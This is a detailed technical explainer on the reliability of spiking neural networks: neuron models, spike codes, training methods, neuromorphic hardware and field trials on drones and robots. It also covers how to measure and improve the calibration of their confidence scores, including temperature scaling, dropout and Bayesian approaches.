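# Trustworthiness of spiking neural networks in real-world use

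## How spiking networks work and what it takes to trust one

A spiking neural network is an artificial neural network whose units send one another brief, all-or-nothing pulses, called spikes, over time. The units of a conventional network (an "ANN" in the literature) pass on continuous numbers instead, and usually produce an answer in a single pass. The idea of the spike comes from nerve cells, which fire only after enough input has built up. Engineers use spiking networks mainly to save power, because a unit that does not fire sends nothing and, on suitable hardware, uses almost no energy. Small drones, battery-powered sensors, wearables and satellites are the usual candidates. In most of those places nobody is there to catch a wrong answer, so good laboratory results are not enough to justify trusting the network.

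### The neuron

The standard building block of a spiking network is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. *A Novel Explainable Out-of-Distribution Detection Approach for Spiking Neural Networks* (Martinez Seras, Del Ser and colleagues, 2022) describes it as the most widely implemented model because it is simple and takes little computation. The neuron stores one value, the membrane potential. At each discrete time step, it multiplies this value by a decay factor between 0 and 1, so part of the value leaks away, and then adds the new input. Inside a network, that input is the sum of incoming spikes, each multiplied by the weight of its connection. If the result reaches a threshold, the neuron emits a spike and the membrane potential resets to zero. Otherwise, the value carries over to the next step.

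In symbols, with u for the membrane potential, s for the spike (1 or 0), λ for the decay, I for the input and θ for the threshold:

u(t) = λ · u(t−1) · (1 − s(t−1)) + I(t)

s(t) = 1 if u(t) ≥ θ, otherwise 0

The factor (1 − s(t−1)) equals zero right after a spike, which resets the neuron by erasing whatever it had stored. *Towards bio-inspired visual navigation* (Jiang, Zhou and Fang, 2026) uses this update, threshold and reset for the neurons of a drone controller, except that the input current also builds up and decays in its own variable.

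With a decay of 0.5 and a threshold of 1, the membrane potential changes as follows for three slightly different constant inputs.

| Time step | Input 0.6 | Input 0.55 | Input 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.825 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1.05: spike | 0.9625 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.6 (after reset) | 1.031: spike | 0.9375 |

With an input of 0.6 the neuron fires at step 3, and with 0.55 at step 4. With 0.5 it never fires, because the distance to the threshold halves at every step, from 0.5 to 0.25 to 0.125 and so on, but never reaches zero. In general, if a neuron with these settings has not yet fired, its membrane potential after t steps is 2I · (1 − 0.5^t). This approaches 2I but never reaches it, so the neuron never fires on a constant input of 0.5 or less.

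The timing of the first spike changes in jumps as the input changes. Every constant input from about 0.572 to 0.666 produces its first spike at step 3, so even quite large changes within that range don't move it. Just below 0.572 the first spike comes at step 4, and at 0.5 there is no spike. Many small disturbances therefore have no effect on a spiking neuron's output, while a few others delay or remove a spike, which is why there are both hopes and worries about the robustness of spiking networks.

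Small changes to the model also matter. Eldeborg Lundin, Winzell and colleagues (2025), in *Drone Detection Using a Low-Power Neuromorphic Virtual Tripwire*, left out the leak because the leaky neuron on their chip needs an external clock and draws substantially more power. Without a leak, the example neuron fires at step 2 with an input of 0.5, and even an input of 0.01 makes it fire after a hundred steps. Faint, steady background noise that would drain away in a leaky neuron can therefore eventually trigger one without a leak.

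### From spikes to an answer

Ordinary data such as images must be converted to spikes before a spiking network can process them. *Edge Intelligence with Spiking Neural Networks* (Deng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of spiking networks on small devices, describes two standard codes. A rate code scales each input value to between 0 and 1 and uses it as the probability of a spike at every time step. A pixel of brightness 0.8 yields about six spikes in eight steps, though any single run may give five or seven. A timing code (also called a temporal code) represents the value by when the spike occurs, with brighter pixels firing earlier. Many networks use neither code and instead receive the raw number at every step, as the neuron in the table did.

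Rate codes cope well with noise, according to Deng and colleagues, but they need more spikes, and therefore more power, and they discard spike timing. Over eight steps, an input of 0.6 makes the example neuron fire at steps 3 and 6, and an input of 0.55 makes it fire at steps 4 and 8. Both inputs produce two spikes, so a spike count cannot distinguish them, but the time of the first spike can. However, a code based on first-spike times depends heavily on a single spike. A random rate code makes failures harder to investigate, because the same image can produce different spikes, and occasionally a different answer, on the next run.

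A spiking network usually has one output neuron for each class, and the neuron that fires most determines the decision. The drone detector of Eldeborg Lundin and colleagues has two output neurons, for "drone" and "no drone", and the one with the higher spike rate determines the result. Hines, Milford and Fischer (2024), in *A compact neuromorphic system for ultra-energy-efficient, on-device robot localization*, used one output neuron for each place on a walking robot's route and counted spikes over one-second windows.

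Over eight time steps, a neuron that fires at most once per step can only produce a spike count from zero to eight, so ties are common. Some designers therefore read the membrane potential of the last layer, which varies continuously, as Jiang and colleagues do to estimate distances. Either kind of score can yield a confidence as well as a class, but that confidence is not necessarily calibrated. If it were, answers given with 80% confidence would be right 80% of the time. The leading class can also change while spikes are still coming in, so answering early saves time and energy at some risk of error.

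### Two ways to train

Training a conventional network involves calculating how the error would change if each weight moved slightly, then moving each weight in the direction that reduces the error. The firing rule disrupts this calculation because its output jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold and is flat everywhere else. The slope is therefore undefined at the threshold and zero everywhere else.

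Surrogate gradients are one way to train a network whose spikes have no usable slope. The network still runs forward with all-or-nothing spikes, but when the training program works backwards from the error, it uses a smooth curve in place of the missing slope. *Spiking Neural Network Control of a Flapping-Wing Robot on Resource-Constrained Hardware* (El Filali, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses the curve 1 / (1 + κ(V − Θ)²), where V is the membrane potential, Θ is the threshold and κ sets how narrow the curve is. With κ at 10 and a threshold of 1, a neuron with a potential of 0.9 gets a slope of 0.91, and one with a potential of 0.5 gets 0.29, so most of the correction goes to neurons that nearly fired or only just fired. Each potential depends on the one at the previous time step, so the program must carry the error back through the time steps as well as through the layers.

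The other main route is conversion. Developers train a conventional network and then transfer it to spiking neurons, typically so that each neuron's firing rate approximates the continuous output of the unit it replaces. Fraunhofer IIS, a German research institute that builds spiking hardware, calls this the most efficient route at present for anyone who already has a working conventional network. Over eight time steps, a firing rate can take only nine values, so an output of 0.3 has to become 2/8 or 3/8. Using more steps makes the approximation closer but increases delay and energy use.

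There are other methods, such as the local rule from neuroscience that Hines and colleagues used to train part of their network. It strengthens a connection when the receiving neuron fires after the sending one. Most work on reliability concerns the two main methods, which affect reliability differently. A converted network keeps whatever the conventional network it came from had learned, including its mistakes, and adds rounding errors. A network trained with surrogate gradients is fitted to its own spikes from the start, but an attacker can use the smooth curve that made the training possible to work out which way to change an input.

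### Event cameras and neuromorphic chips

Spiking networks often take their input from an event camera, a sensor that suits them. An ordinary camera sends full frames at fixed intervals. In an event camera, each pixel works independently and reports only when the logarithm of its brightness has changed by more than a set amount since its last report. Each report, called an event, contains the pixel's position, the time and whether the pixel got brighter or darker. The timing is accurate to microseconds, and a still scene produces almost no data.

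The output therefore depends on movement as well as on what is in view. In simulated flights, the drone of Jiang and colleagues reached its target in all 48 attempts at a top speed of 2 metres per second but in 45 of 48 at 0.5. Three failures are few, but there is a plausible physical explanation. At low speed, distant obstacles generate fewer events, so the distance estimates get worse and the drone turns away late. A conventional network using the same kind of events also dropped from 47 successes to 45, which suggests that the weakness comes from the sensor rather than the spiking network. When the walking robot turned, activity spread across the whole field of view and over many output neurons. Hines and colleagues attribute the drop in correct first guesses, from 64% indoors to 33% outdoors, to this spread. Training data for such a system need to cover speeds and manoeuvres as well as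 scenery.

A neuromorphic chip is a processor built to run spiking networks. It keeps the connection weights next to the circuits that act as neurons and computes when a spike arrives, whereas a graphics processor performs all its multiplications, including those by zero, at every tick of a clock. The chips vary widely in how many neurons they hold. *The SpiNNaker2 chip* (2026) lists about 131,000 for Intel's research chip Loihi, just over a million for its successor Loihi 2, and 150,000 for SpiNNaker2. SynSense's Speck combines an event camera of 128 × 128 pixels with a processor that holds up to nine layers and 328,000 neurons. SENNA, from Fraunhofer IIS, has 1,024 neurons and is meant for simple sensor signals.

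In October 2026, Courtois, Marabotto and colleagues still judged neuromorphic hardware not mature enough to run complex spiking networks on board satellites, in *Evaluating Spiking MoveNet Deployability for Near-Future Onboard Spiking Satellite Pose Estimation*, work that involved the French space agency. The low-power Xylo chip stores weights and membrane potentials as 8-bit integers, and training in *Neuromorphic Energy-Aware Learning for Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation* (2026) had to imitate this truncation to keep performance from falling on the chip. If hardware could represent only multiples of 0.1, it would have to round the example neuron's input of 0.55 to 0.6, which would make the neuron fire a step early, or to 0.5, which would never make it fire.

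Some chips build the neurons as analog circuits, whose behaviour can vary from one copy to the next. The Pulsar, a microcontroller that the Dutch company Innatera launched in May 2025, has four analog spiking cores and twelve digital ones, according to IEEE Spectrum.

### What has run outside the laboratory

Reports of spiking systems in real-world use often describe a mix of neuromorphic hardware, simulated spikes and ordinary computing, and the labels do not always make this clear.

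In the most ambitious recent trial, published in October 2026, Jiang and colleagues tested a drone that flies around obstacles to a target point using an event camera and spiking networks. The network that chooses the flight path ran on a real Loihi chip attached to a computer off the drone, which exchanged data with the aircraft by radio. The larger spiking networks, which turn events into distances and features, were simulated on board on an Nvidia Jetson, a small conventional computer. The drone worked out its own position with an ordinary frame camera. It reached the target in seven of ten indoor flights and nine of ten outdoor ones. With so few flights, the indoor result is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true success rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

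The energy figures also mix measurements and estimates. On the Loihi chip, the path network used 0.81 millijoules per decision above idle, against 3.02 for its conventional counterpart on the Jetson in power-saving mode, and both figures were measured. The claim that the perception network needs under a fifth of the energy of a conventional one is an estimate based on counting operations, and nobody measured the saving on the Jetson, where the network ran. The two versions perform almost the same number of operations, around 563 million, so the whole saving depends on the assumption that an addition uses less energy than a multiplication followed by an addition.

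In May 2026, El Filali and colleagues reported untethered indoor flights of a 26-gram flapping-wing robot steered by two spiking networks. The networks ran on an ordinary microcontroller that costs about five dollars, not on a neuromorphic chip. One network estimated the robot's attitude and the other controlled its wings, and both had learned by imitating a classical flight controller. Compared with a conventional network on the same microcontroller, the spiking version cut computing time from 1,059 to 680 microseconds and power from 0.033 to 0.027 watts. The flights and savings are real, but a buyer can't learn from them how neuromorphic hardware behaves.

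The third case is a drone detector from the Swedish Defence Research Agency, described in September 2025. An upward-facing Speck chip raises an alarm when a drone crosses its view. Here the complete network ran on the chip, and Eldeborg Lundin and colleagues also tested the same network in simulation. The chip detected considerably more drones than the simulation did, at a similar rate of false alarms, and the team did not investigate why. Although the chip did better than its simulation this time, the simulation was still an inaccurate guide to the chip's performance.

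The Swedish team also found that the detector recognises drones by the shape of their bodies. Spinning propellers leave a distinctive rhythm in event data, which a spiking network ought to be good at picking up, but accuracy did not fall when the researchers removed the propellers from computer-generated test drones. The reliance on shape probably explains why the network grew unreliable above roughly 15 metres, where a drone covers only a few pixels.

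Commercial use is harder to judge. Neuromorphic devices were not widely used when IEEE Spectrum covered the launch of Innatera's Pulsar chip. At the CES trade show in 2026, Innatera said that partners had since designed the chip into products, including a monitor for the health of electric motors, but this is the company's own claim. TechTarget's *Is neuromorphic computing the future of AI hardware?*, a 2026 opinion piece, finds no compelling high-volume application where neuromorphic hardware beats the alternatives. For very small drones, the review *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (2026) calls neuromorphic control an emerging technology and not yet a standard tool, partly because well-tuned classical controllers already do the job on cheap processors. The evidence available today comes from a handful of short trials, with very little record of long-term use.

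### What trust requires

Suppose the operator of a power station wants to rely on a detector like the Swedish one. A confidence score makes an alarm more useful, but only if the score matches how often alarms with that score are right. The operator also needs to know how many more errors the detector makes if it answers before all the spikes are in. Some day an object will fly over that resembles nothing in the training data, and the detector should flag it as unfamiliar instead of assigning it to a known class.

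The training recordings came from a single overcast day in February, at two sites in southern Sweden, and a summer sky with sun and moving clouds will produce different events. An intruder may also change the input on purpose, for example by altering their outline to fool a network that relies on shape. Digital attacks can work with far smaller changes. The chip also has to be reliable, since a flipped bit in memory can undo careful training. Deng and colleagues point out that an attacker could slip poisoned examples into the recordings a device learns from. They add that devices that learn together can leak private information through the updates they exchange, even if the recordings never leave the devices.

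Two of these demands, coping with change and noticing the unfamiliar, are easy to confuse because both concern distribution shift, which is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Martinez Seras and colleagues distinguish covariate shift, in which the classes stay the same but their appearance changes, from semantic shift, in which an input belongs to a class the network never learned. For a robot that recognises places, a known street at night is a covariate shift, and a street missing from its map is a semantic shift.

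The robot should respond differently in these two cases. On the known street at night, it should still name the street. On the unmapped street, every name it could give is wrong, so it should decline to answer. By default it will name one anyway, because some output neuron always has the highest count. Out-of-distribution detection flags inputs that do not resemble the training data. In the strict usage of Martinez Seras and colleagues, it addresses only semantic shift, as on the unmapped street. A detector that also rejected every familiar street after dark would be safe but nearly useless.

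Whether an unfamiliar input counts as covariate shift depends on how the classes are labelled. The Swedish detector has a "no drone" class for everything that is not a drone, and its examples were moving branches and thrown balls. A large bird belongs to that class, so it formally counts as covariate shift, even though the network was not trained on anything like it. Before testing, someone has to decide whether the detector should classify a bird or report it as unknown.

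### Comparing with a conventional network

Most claims about the reliability of spiking networks compare them with conventional networks, for example by calling them more robust or less well calibrated. Such a comparison is meaningful only if the spikes are the main difference between the two networks.

The two networks should have the same layers and roughly the same number of weights. Jiang and colleagues did this by replacing every spiking module with its conventional counterpart and flying both versions through the same simulated courses. At three top speeds, the spiking version succeeded in 45, 46 and 48 of 48 runs and the conventional one in 45, 47 and 47, so they performed about equally well. The real flights did not include a conventional network for comparison, so they show that the spiking system can work but not whether the spikes helped or hurt. The walking robot provides even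 less evidence on this point, because Hines and colleagues compared it with a simple method that subtracts one image from another rather than with a conventional network.

Training data should also match, and in the Swedish comparison it didn't. The conventional network did better at high altitudes, but it had trained on recordings from all altitudes, while the spiking network had trained only on those from 10 metres. The inputs also differed, since the spiking network received brightening and darkening events separately and the conventional one received them combined. We therefore can't tell how much of the gap comes from the spikes. The team had tried to train the spiking network on recordings from all altitudes but found it too difficult. That is a finding about training spiking networks, but it is little evidence of how an equally well-trained one would perform at different heights.

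Clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on undisturbed inputs, is easy to overlook. If a spiking network dropped from 80% to 60% in fog and a conventional one dropped from 95% to 70%, the spiking network would lose less accuracy but still be the worse choice in fog. A fair comparison gives accuracy both with and without the disturbance, or uses networks with equal clean accuracy.

The last condition is equal effort in testing. It matters most for deliberate attacks, which usually follow the slope of the network's error to find a damaging change. An attacker can compute that slope directly for a conventional network, but a spiking network has almost none, so the attacker has to choose a surrogate. If the surrogate is poor, the attack fails and the network looks robust only because the test was weak. Both networks should face attacks of the same permitted size, tuned with the same care.

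Deng and colleagues note that most evaluations of spiking networks on small devices use boards such as the Raspberry Pi or the Jetson, which were not designed for spikes, and that this may bias the results. They propose evaluating the algorithm and the complete system separately. In the Swedish power figures, the conventional network's estimated draw was about 2,641 milliwatts, compared with a few for the Speck, but all except 0.74 milliwatts of that was the Nvidia board's idle consumption. The Speck system does use far less power, but most of the difference comes from the board rather than the network.

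## Checking whether the network's confidence matches its accuracy

Suppose the power station's detector raises an alarm with 95% confidence. A single alarm cannot show whether such alarms are correct 95% of the time, so testers measure calibration on many labelled inputs that the network did not see in training.

In the literature on spiking networks, "SNN calibration" often means repairing the errors that arise when developers convert a conventional network into a spiking one, rather than matching the network's confidence to its accuracy. *Artificial to Spiking Neural Networks Conversion for Scientific Machine Learning* (2023) uses the term this way, for a method that adjusts the biases, or the weights and biases, of each layer in turn. A network repaired this way can still be badly overconfident.

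### Measuring the gap

The usual measure is expected calibration error. Testers sort the answers into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers. They then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. With N answers in total and n of them in a given bin:

expected calibration error = sum over all bins of (n / N) · |accuracy − confidence|

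A test with 1,000 answers might look like this.

| Answers | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 95% | 90% | 0.05 | 0.030 |
| 300 | 75% | 60% | 0.15 | 0.045 |
| 100 | 55% | 50% | 0.05 | 0.005 |

The last column adds up to 0.08, so confidence and accuracy differ by 8 percentage points on average.

A reliability diagram plots the same bins as points, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical one. With perfect calibration, all points lie on the diagonal. In the example they all lie below it, so the network is overconfident. The calibration error alone does not show this because it ignores the sign of each gap. If the middle group had been right 90% of the time instead of 60%, the error would still be 0.08, although those 300 answers would now be underconfident. *Uncertainty Quantification for Motor Imagery BCI*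 (2025), a study of classifiers for brain signals, therefore adds a net calibration error, which keeps the sign. If overconfidence counts as positive, the net error is 0.08 for the original example and −0.01 for the altered one.

An average can also hide differences between situations, as *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025) points out. For example, a detector that always reports 90% confidence might be right 99% of the time by day but only 81% at night. If it is used equally often in both, its overall calibration error is zero, even though it is overconfident at night. Computing the error separately for each condition that matters reveals the problem.

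The bins can distort the result. Most of an overconfident network's answers fall into the top few bins, so those bins largely determine the overall figure. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) also reports an adaptive version in which every bin holds the same number of answers. Neither version works well on a small test set. If a bin holds two answers at 80% confidence, its accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, which differs from the confidence by at least 20 points even if the network is perfectly calibrated.

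A low calibration error also does not make a network useful. If one recording in a hundred contains a drone, a detector that always answers "no drone" with 99% confidence has a calibration error of zero but never finds a drone. Testers therefore add a second measure, usually log-loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the true answer, averaged over the test. For a detector with two classes, a correct answer at 95% confidence adds 0.05 to the total before averaging, and a wrong one adds 3.0. In the group of 600 above, where 90% of the answers are right, reporting 95% confidence gives an average log-loss of 0.346, and reporting 90% would lower it to 0.325. Log-loss also falls when accuracy rises, so a lower value does not prove better calibration. The Brier score, which squares the differences between probabilities and outcomes, also depends on both accuracy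 and calibration but penalizes confident mistakes less.

### Confidence that grows with time

A conventional network usually gives one answer with one confidence, whereas a spiking network's confidence changes at every time step. The common way of computing this confidence makes it grow almost automatically.

The softmax function is a common way to turn class scores into confidences. It raises e to the power of each class's score and divides by the sum of the results. If the scores are spike counts and two output neurons have fired 3 and 2 times, the leading class gets e³ / (e³ + e²), or 73%. If the network runs four times as long at the same firing rates, the counts become 12 and 8, and the confidence rises to 98%. The confidence depends only on the difference between the counts, which grows in proportion to time. If one neuron fires d more spikes per step than the other, the confidence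 after t steps is 1 / (1 + e^(−d·t)), which approaches 100% as t grows, however small the lead.

Rising confidence makes sense if each step brings new evidence, as when an event camera records an approaching drone. A still image fed into the network again at every step adds no new evidence. The example neuron with an input of 0.6 fires at every third step for as long as the input lasts, and these repeated spikes still raise the softmax confidence.

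The network tends to be underconfident at the start. With ten classes and one output spike so far, a softmax over the spike counts gives the leading class a probability of only 23%, even if the first spike comes from the correct neuron far more often than that.

Chen, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Knowing When to Stop*, compared a spiking network's average confidence with its accuracy over time on MNIST-DVS, a set of event-camera recordings of handwritten digits moving on a screen. The network had one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons and ran for 80 time steps. Its average confidence was below its accuracy at first and above it later. The two averages cross at some point in between, but the network may not be calibrated even then, because underconfident and overconfident answers can cancel out in the average.

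Chen and colleagues trained their network with surrogate gradients, but converted networks have the same problem. Li, Jones and Furber (2023) found this in *Unleashing the Potential of Spiking Neural Networks with Dynamic Confidence*, using CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Averaged over 10,000 test images, confidence reached nearly 100% after only a few steps, so it could no longer distinguish safe answers from doubtful ones. Li and colleagues attribute this to outputs that keep accumulating, whether the output layer counts spikes or adds up its membrane potential without firing.

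More time steps can therefore worsen calibration without improving accuracy. In *Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Spiking Neural Networks via MC-dropout*, Sun, Yin and Bohté (2023) trained separate networks for different numbers of steps on CIFAR-10. The standard version had an accuracy of 88.2% and a calibration error of 0.014 with one step, compared with 88.0% and 0.069 with ten. This result is consistent with worsening calibration over time, although it doesn't track a single network. A calibration figure for a spiking network is meaningful only alongside the number of time steps used, so a developer who changes that number has to measure calibration again.

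### Comparison with conventional networks

Conventional deep networks are often overconfident too, and all the deep-learning methods in the brain-signal study were. A buyer needs to know whether a spiking network that has finished running is more overconfident than a conventional one, but very few experiments allow a fair comparison.

The closest match comes from medicine. Rudnicka, Szczepanski and Pregowska (2025), in *Spiking Neural Networks for CT-Based Liver Lesion Presence Classification*, tested networks that use CT scans to detect whether a patient has a liver lesion. Their conventional network and their main spiking network, from the SNNDeep framework, have the same convolutional layers and about 114,000 and 113,000 trainable parameters, respectively. The spiking network runs for eight time steps. The study used the same five random divisions of patients into training, validation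 and test groups for both networks, and no patient's slices appeared in more than one group. The table gives means and standard deviations over the five divisions.

| Data | Network | Accuracy | Expected calibration error | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First CT set | Conventional | 91.5% | 0.431 ± 0.092 | 0.403 ± 0.205 |
| First CT set | Spiking | 95.4% | 0.316 ± 0.117 | 0.679 ± 0.015 |
| Second CT set | Conventional | 89.6% | 0.238 ± 0.126 | 0.498 ± 0.224 |
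| Second CT set | Spiking | 81.6% | 0.159 ± 0.039 | 0.460 ± 0.154 |

The spiking network has a lower calibration error than the conventional network on both datasets. It also has a lower log-loss on the second dataset, but the conventional network has a lower log-loss on the first. Rudnicka and colleagues use log-loss when they call the conventional network better calibrated on the first dataset, so which network is judged better calibrated depends on both the dataset and the measure.

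The spiking network classified 95% of patients in the first set correctly, but its log-loss was 0.679, barely better than the 0.693 that a model would score by giving every patient a 50% chance of a lesion. Its log-loss also barely varied between the five divisions. Most of its probabilities were probably close to 50%, so they ranked the patients well but were almost no help to a doctor in judging how sure to be.

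The conventional network's reported calibration error on that set, 0.431, is inconsistent with its log-loss of 0.403. With two classes, the expected calibration error cannot exceed the average probability that the network gave to the wrong answer, and a log-loss of 0.403 limits that average to 1 − e^(−0.403), or about 0.33. The calculation must therefore have departed from the usual definition. It may have compared the probability of a lesion with the share of correct answers, which would count a confident and correct "no lesion" as a large error. The calibration errors in this study are therefore weak evidence in favor of either network.

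Even without this problem, the numbers would be unreliable. Each test group had only 25 to 27 patients, and on the second set the differences between the networks are smaller than the spread between divisions. Each patient's score was also the highest probability for any single slice, which raises the probabilities for every network. The calibration error itself can be misleading. A third model in the study, a simple classifier based on spike timing, had the lowest error on the first set (0.248) with an accuracy of only 78.5%, and by far the highest error on the second (0.543).

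Other studies that measure calibration in spiking networks mostly compare one spiking network with another. *SpikeMatch* (Yang, Oh and colleagues, 2025), for instance, reports calibration errors and reliability diagrams for several methods of training with few labels, all on the same spiking architecture. Chen and colleagues called the subject underexplored in 2023, and it still is. Nobody has shown that spiking itself makes a network better or worse calibrated at the end of its run.

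### Rescaling the outputs

The easiest remedy is temperature scaling. Developers divide all the output scores by one number, the temperature, before applying softmax, and choose the temperature that gives the lowest log-loss on held-out labelled data. With a temperature of 4, spike counts of 12 and 8 become 3 and 2, and the confidence drops from 98% to 73%. The order of the scores does not change, so the network gives the same answers and its accuracy stays the same.

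However, a single temperature suits only one stopping time. If the network stops earlier, at spike counts of 3 and 2, the same temperature of 4 gives a confidence of 56%. A network that may answer at different times needs a temperature for each time, or a rule that sets the temperature according to the time.

Li and colleagues combine two corrections to try to make the spiking network end its run with the same confidence as the conventional network it came from. They apply temperature scaling to the conventional network before conversion, using 5,000 held-out images for CIFAR-10, and then divide the spiking network's outputs by a further constant. This constant is the total number of time steps for one conversion method, while for the other it depends on the precision of the hidden layers and equals 3 at two bits.

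After this correction, average confidence rose gradually along with accuracy instead of shooting up to 100%. It is harder to say how closely the two agreed, because Li and colleagues wanted to use confidence to stop runs early and reported time saved rather than calibration errors. The correction is also designed to fix confidence only at the end of the run. Confidence at intermediate steps is better than before, but nothing ensures that it matches accuracy.

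The check takes little work. Someone has to collect labelled data from the place of use, and the device has to compute a softmax at every step at which it might answer. The computation grows with the number of steps times the number of classes, and is trivial for ten classes on an ordinary processor. It is harder on a neuromorphic chip, because softmax needs the scores of all output neurons together. Li and colleagues suggest replacing softmax on these chips with output neurons that inhibit one another. SpikeCP, a method by Chen and colleagues based on conformal prediction, uses the network's scores but does not need them to be calibrated.

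### Dropping neurons at random

Temperature scaling lowers the network's confidence in every answer by the same rule. Other methods look for doubtful answers by checking whether slightly different networks give the same output.

Dropout is a training technique that silences a random selection of neurons at each training step, so that the network does not depend too heavily on any of them. Monte Carlo dropout keeps silencing neurons after training. The same input runs through the network several times with different neurons silenced, and the average of the resulting probabilities becomes the confidence. If the runs disagree, the average is low. This method takes a lot of computation in a spiking network because every run takes several time steps, so five runs of eight steps each require forty steps for one answer.

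Sun and colleagues found a way to do this in one run. Their network silences different neurons at each time step and averages the probabilities over the steps, so each step serves as a separate run. They also trained the network to answer correctly at every step, not just the last. The following CIFAR-10 results are averages over five trainings.

| Spiking network | Steps per answer | Accuracy | Expected calibration error | Log-loss |
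|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4 | 88.9% | 0.058 | 0.43 |
| Dropout across steps, one run | 4 | 90.2% | 0.040 | 0.38 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, five runs | 20 | 90.5% | 0.026 | 0.32 |
| Standard | 8 | 88.5% | 0.067 | 0.47 |
| Dropout across steps, one run | 8 | 90.8% | 0.043 | 0.37 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, five runs | 40 | 90.4% | 0.037 | 0.35 |

The one-run version removes about a third of the calibration error without adding time steps. Five full runs remove more, and an ensemble of five separately trained networks, each run for four time steps, reduced the error to 0.012.

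It is less clear whether the random silencing of neurons (dropout) causes the improvement. The one-run version differs from the standard network in its dropout, its averaging over steps and its training. When Sun and colleagues varied the share of silenced neurons, accuracy and the Brier score hardly changed between 10% and 50% and got worse above that. If the silencing caused most of the improvement, a fivefold change in it should have had a noticeable effect. The averaging and the altered training may matter more, and a developer could keep both without any randomness when the network is in use.

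A variant that silences connections instead of neurons reportedly does better still, with a calibration error of 0.026 in a single run, but this result may be a mistake. Its accuracy, Brier score and calibration error, including their spreads, match those of five-run dropout with four steps, apart from rounding. One set of figures may be in the wrong table, so neither is safe to rely on until someone repeats the experiment.

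The standard network with one time step is a simpler option for still images. Its calibration error was 0.014, lower than that of any dropout version, and its log-loss was 0.36. Its accuracy was 2.6 percentage points below that of the best dropout version. An operator who cares more about calibration than about that difference could use a network trained for a single step.

On MNIST, an easy set of small grey images of handwritten digits, dropout across eight steps reduced the calibration error from 0.004 to 0.0012. However, the standard network was better calibrated during the first three steps, so the method suits networks that run all eight steps. On CIFAR-100, a harder task with a hundred classes, the standard network was right 62% of the time and its calibration error was much higher, at 0.167. Dropout across steps improved both figures.

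Sun and colleagues also tested their network on images with noise, blur and other damage at five levels of severity. It was better calibrated than a standard network with temperature scaling at the first four levels, and about equal at the worst. A temperature chosen on clean images may not fit damaged ones.

### Bayesian spiking networks

Dropout is a rough substitute for Bayesian training, which is more principled. Ordinary training produces one value for each weight, although limited data would support many other values almost as well. Bayesian training instead keeps a probability distribution over the weights. If the data don't determine a weight precisely, its distribution stays wide, and the network gives less confident answers for inputs that depend on that weight.

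Skatchkovsky, Jang and Simeone (2022), in *Bayesian Continual Learning via Spiking Neural Networks*, developed Bayesian training for spiking networks, both for ordinary weights and for weights that can only be +1 or −1. The trained system draws several sets of weights, runs the network with each and averages the answers. It can draw new sets for every input, which takes more time, or draw them once and store them, which takes more memory. Storing ten sets takes ten times the space of storing one. On Intel's Lava software, which emulates neuromorphic hardware with its limited weight precision, Skatchkovsky and colleagues found better calibration than with ordinary training. The extra time or memory is a serious obstacle on devices that use spiking networks because time and memory are scarce.

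Zheng, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Stochastic Spiking Neuron Based SNN Can be Inherently Bayesian*, propose using the randomness that the hardware already produces. Their neuron is a magnetic tunnel junction, a tiny device with two magnetic layers that flips between two states. Heat makes the flipping random, with a probability that rises smoothly with voltage and passes 50% at about 0.5 volts. The device behaves like a neuron whose threshold changes at random from step to step. The weights stay fixed, and training takes the random thresholds into account.

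The case for calling this Bayesian is that a random threshold can stand in for random weights. If a neuron has many inputs and every weight varies a little at random, the variations add up to roughly bell-shaped noise on its membrane potential, which has the same effect as noise on the threshold. This equivalence holds for the output of one neuron at a time. However, the noise of a physical device may not reflect how much uncertainty the training data left, and only a calibration test can show whether the resulting confidence matches the network's accuracy.

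Zheng and colleagues ran that test only on MNIST and measured log-loss rather than calibration error. Their network, with two hidden layers of 400 neurons, reached a log-loss of 0.032 and an accuracy of 99.07%. The best conventional Bayesian network with the same layer sizes in their comparison had a log-loss of 0.041 and an accuracy of 98.69%. Some of the difference in log-loss must come from the higher accuracy, and the training methods also differed. The spiking network used 40 runs of eight steps per image to reach 0.032. With two runs, or 16 steps in all, its log-loss was 0.038.

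One run of 16 steps had a log-loss of 0.065, much worse than two runs of eight steps, though accuracy was practically the same. Zheng and colleagues attribute the difference to the benefit of a second sample. But their neurons keep no memory from one step to the next, so both arrangements consist of 16 independent random draws and differ only in how the spikes are turned into probabilities. The longer run is most likely overconfident for the same reason as the counts of 12 and 8. If so, a suitable temperature might achieve much of the same improvement.

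The hardware test used only 100 images and a network with 20 hidden neurons. The devices gave the same overall accuracy as the simulation, with a slightly higher log-loss for some digits, mainly 0 and 9. Zheng and colleagues measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 but not calibration.

Expectation propagation avoids repeated runs. Yao, McLaughlin and Altmann (2025), in *Training of Spiking Neural Networks with Expectation-Propagation*, store a mean and a variance for each weight and update them by passing means and variances forwards and backwards through the layers. The method doesn't use gradients, so it needs no surrogate gradient. Once trained, the network computes its average output and the uncertainty of that output in one forward pass, without sampling weights. Yao and colleagues cannot guarantee that training converges, although it did in their experiments.

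The measured benefit is slight so far. On MNIST, with 10,000 training images and no hidden layer, expectation propagation with ordinary firing reached 86% accuracy and a test loss of 0.12, against 88% and 0.09 for a network trained with surrogate gradients. A version with randomly firing neurons came closer, with 87% and 0.09. With a hidden layer and 1,000 training images, expectation propagation reached 83% and 0.14, against 85% and 0.09 for surrogate gradients. The comparison somewhat favours surrogate gradients, because Yao and colleagues stopped that network's training when the test loss began to rise, which nobody could do in practice. They did not report a calibration error.

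The method appeared to do better than its rival at estimating a curve from 600 noisy points with stretches of data missing. Its average squared error was 0.040, against 0.046 for the rival, and its uncertainty estimates in the gaps were consistent with the true curve. But all these networks ran for a single time step and never accumulated spikes, so the experiments cannot show whether the method would prevent overconfidence over a longer run.

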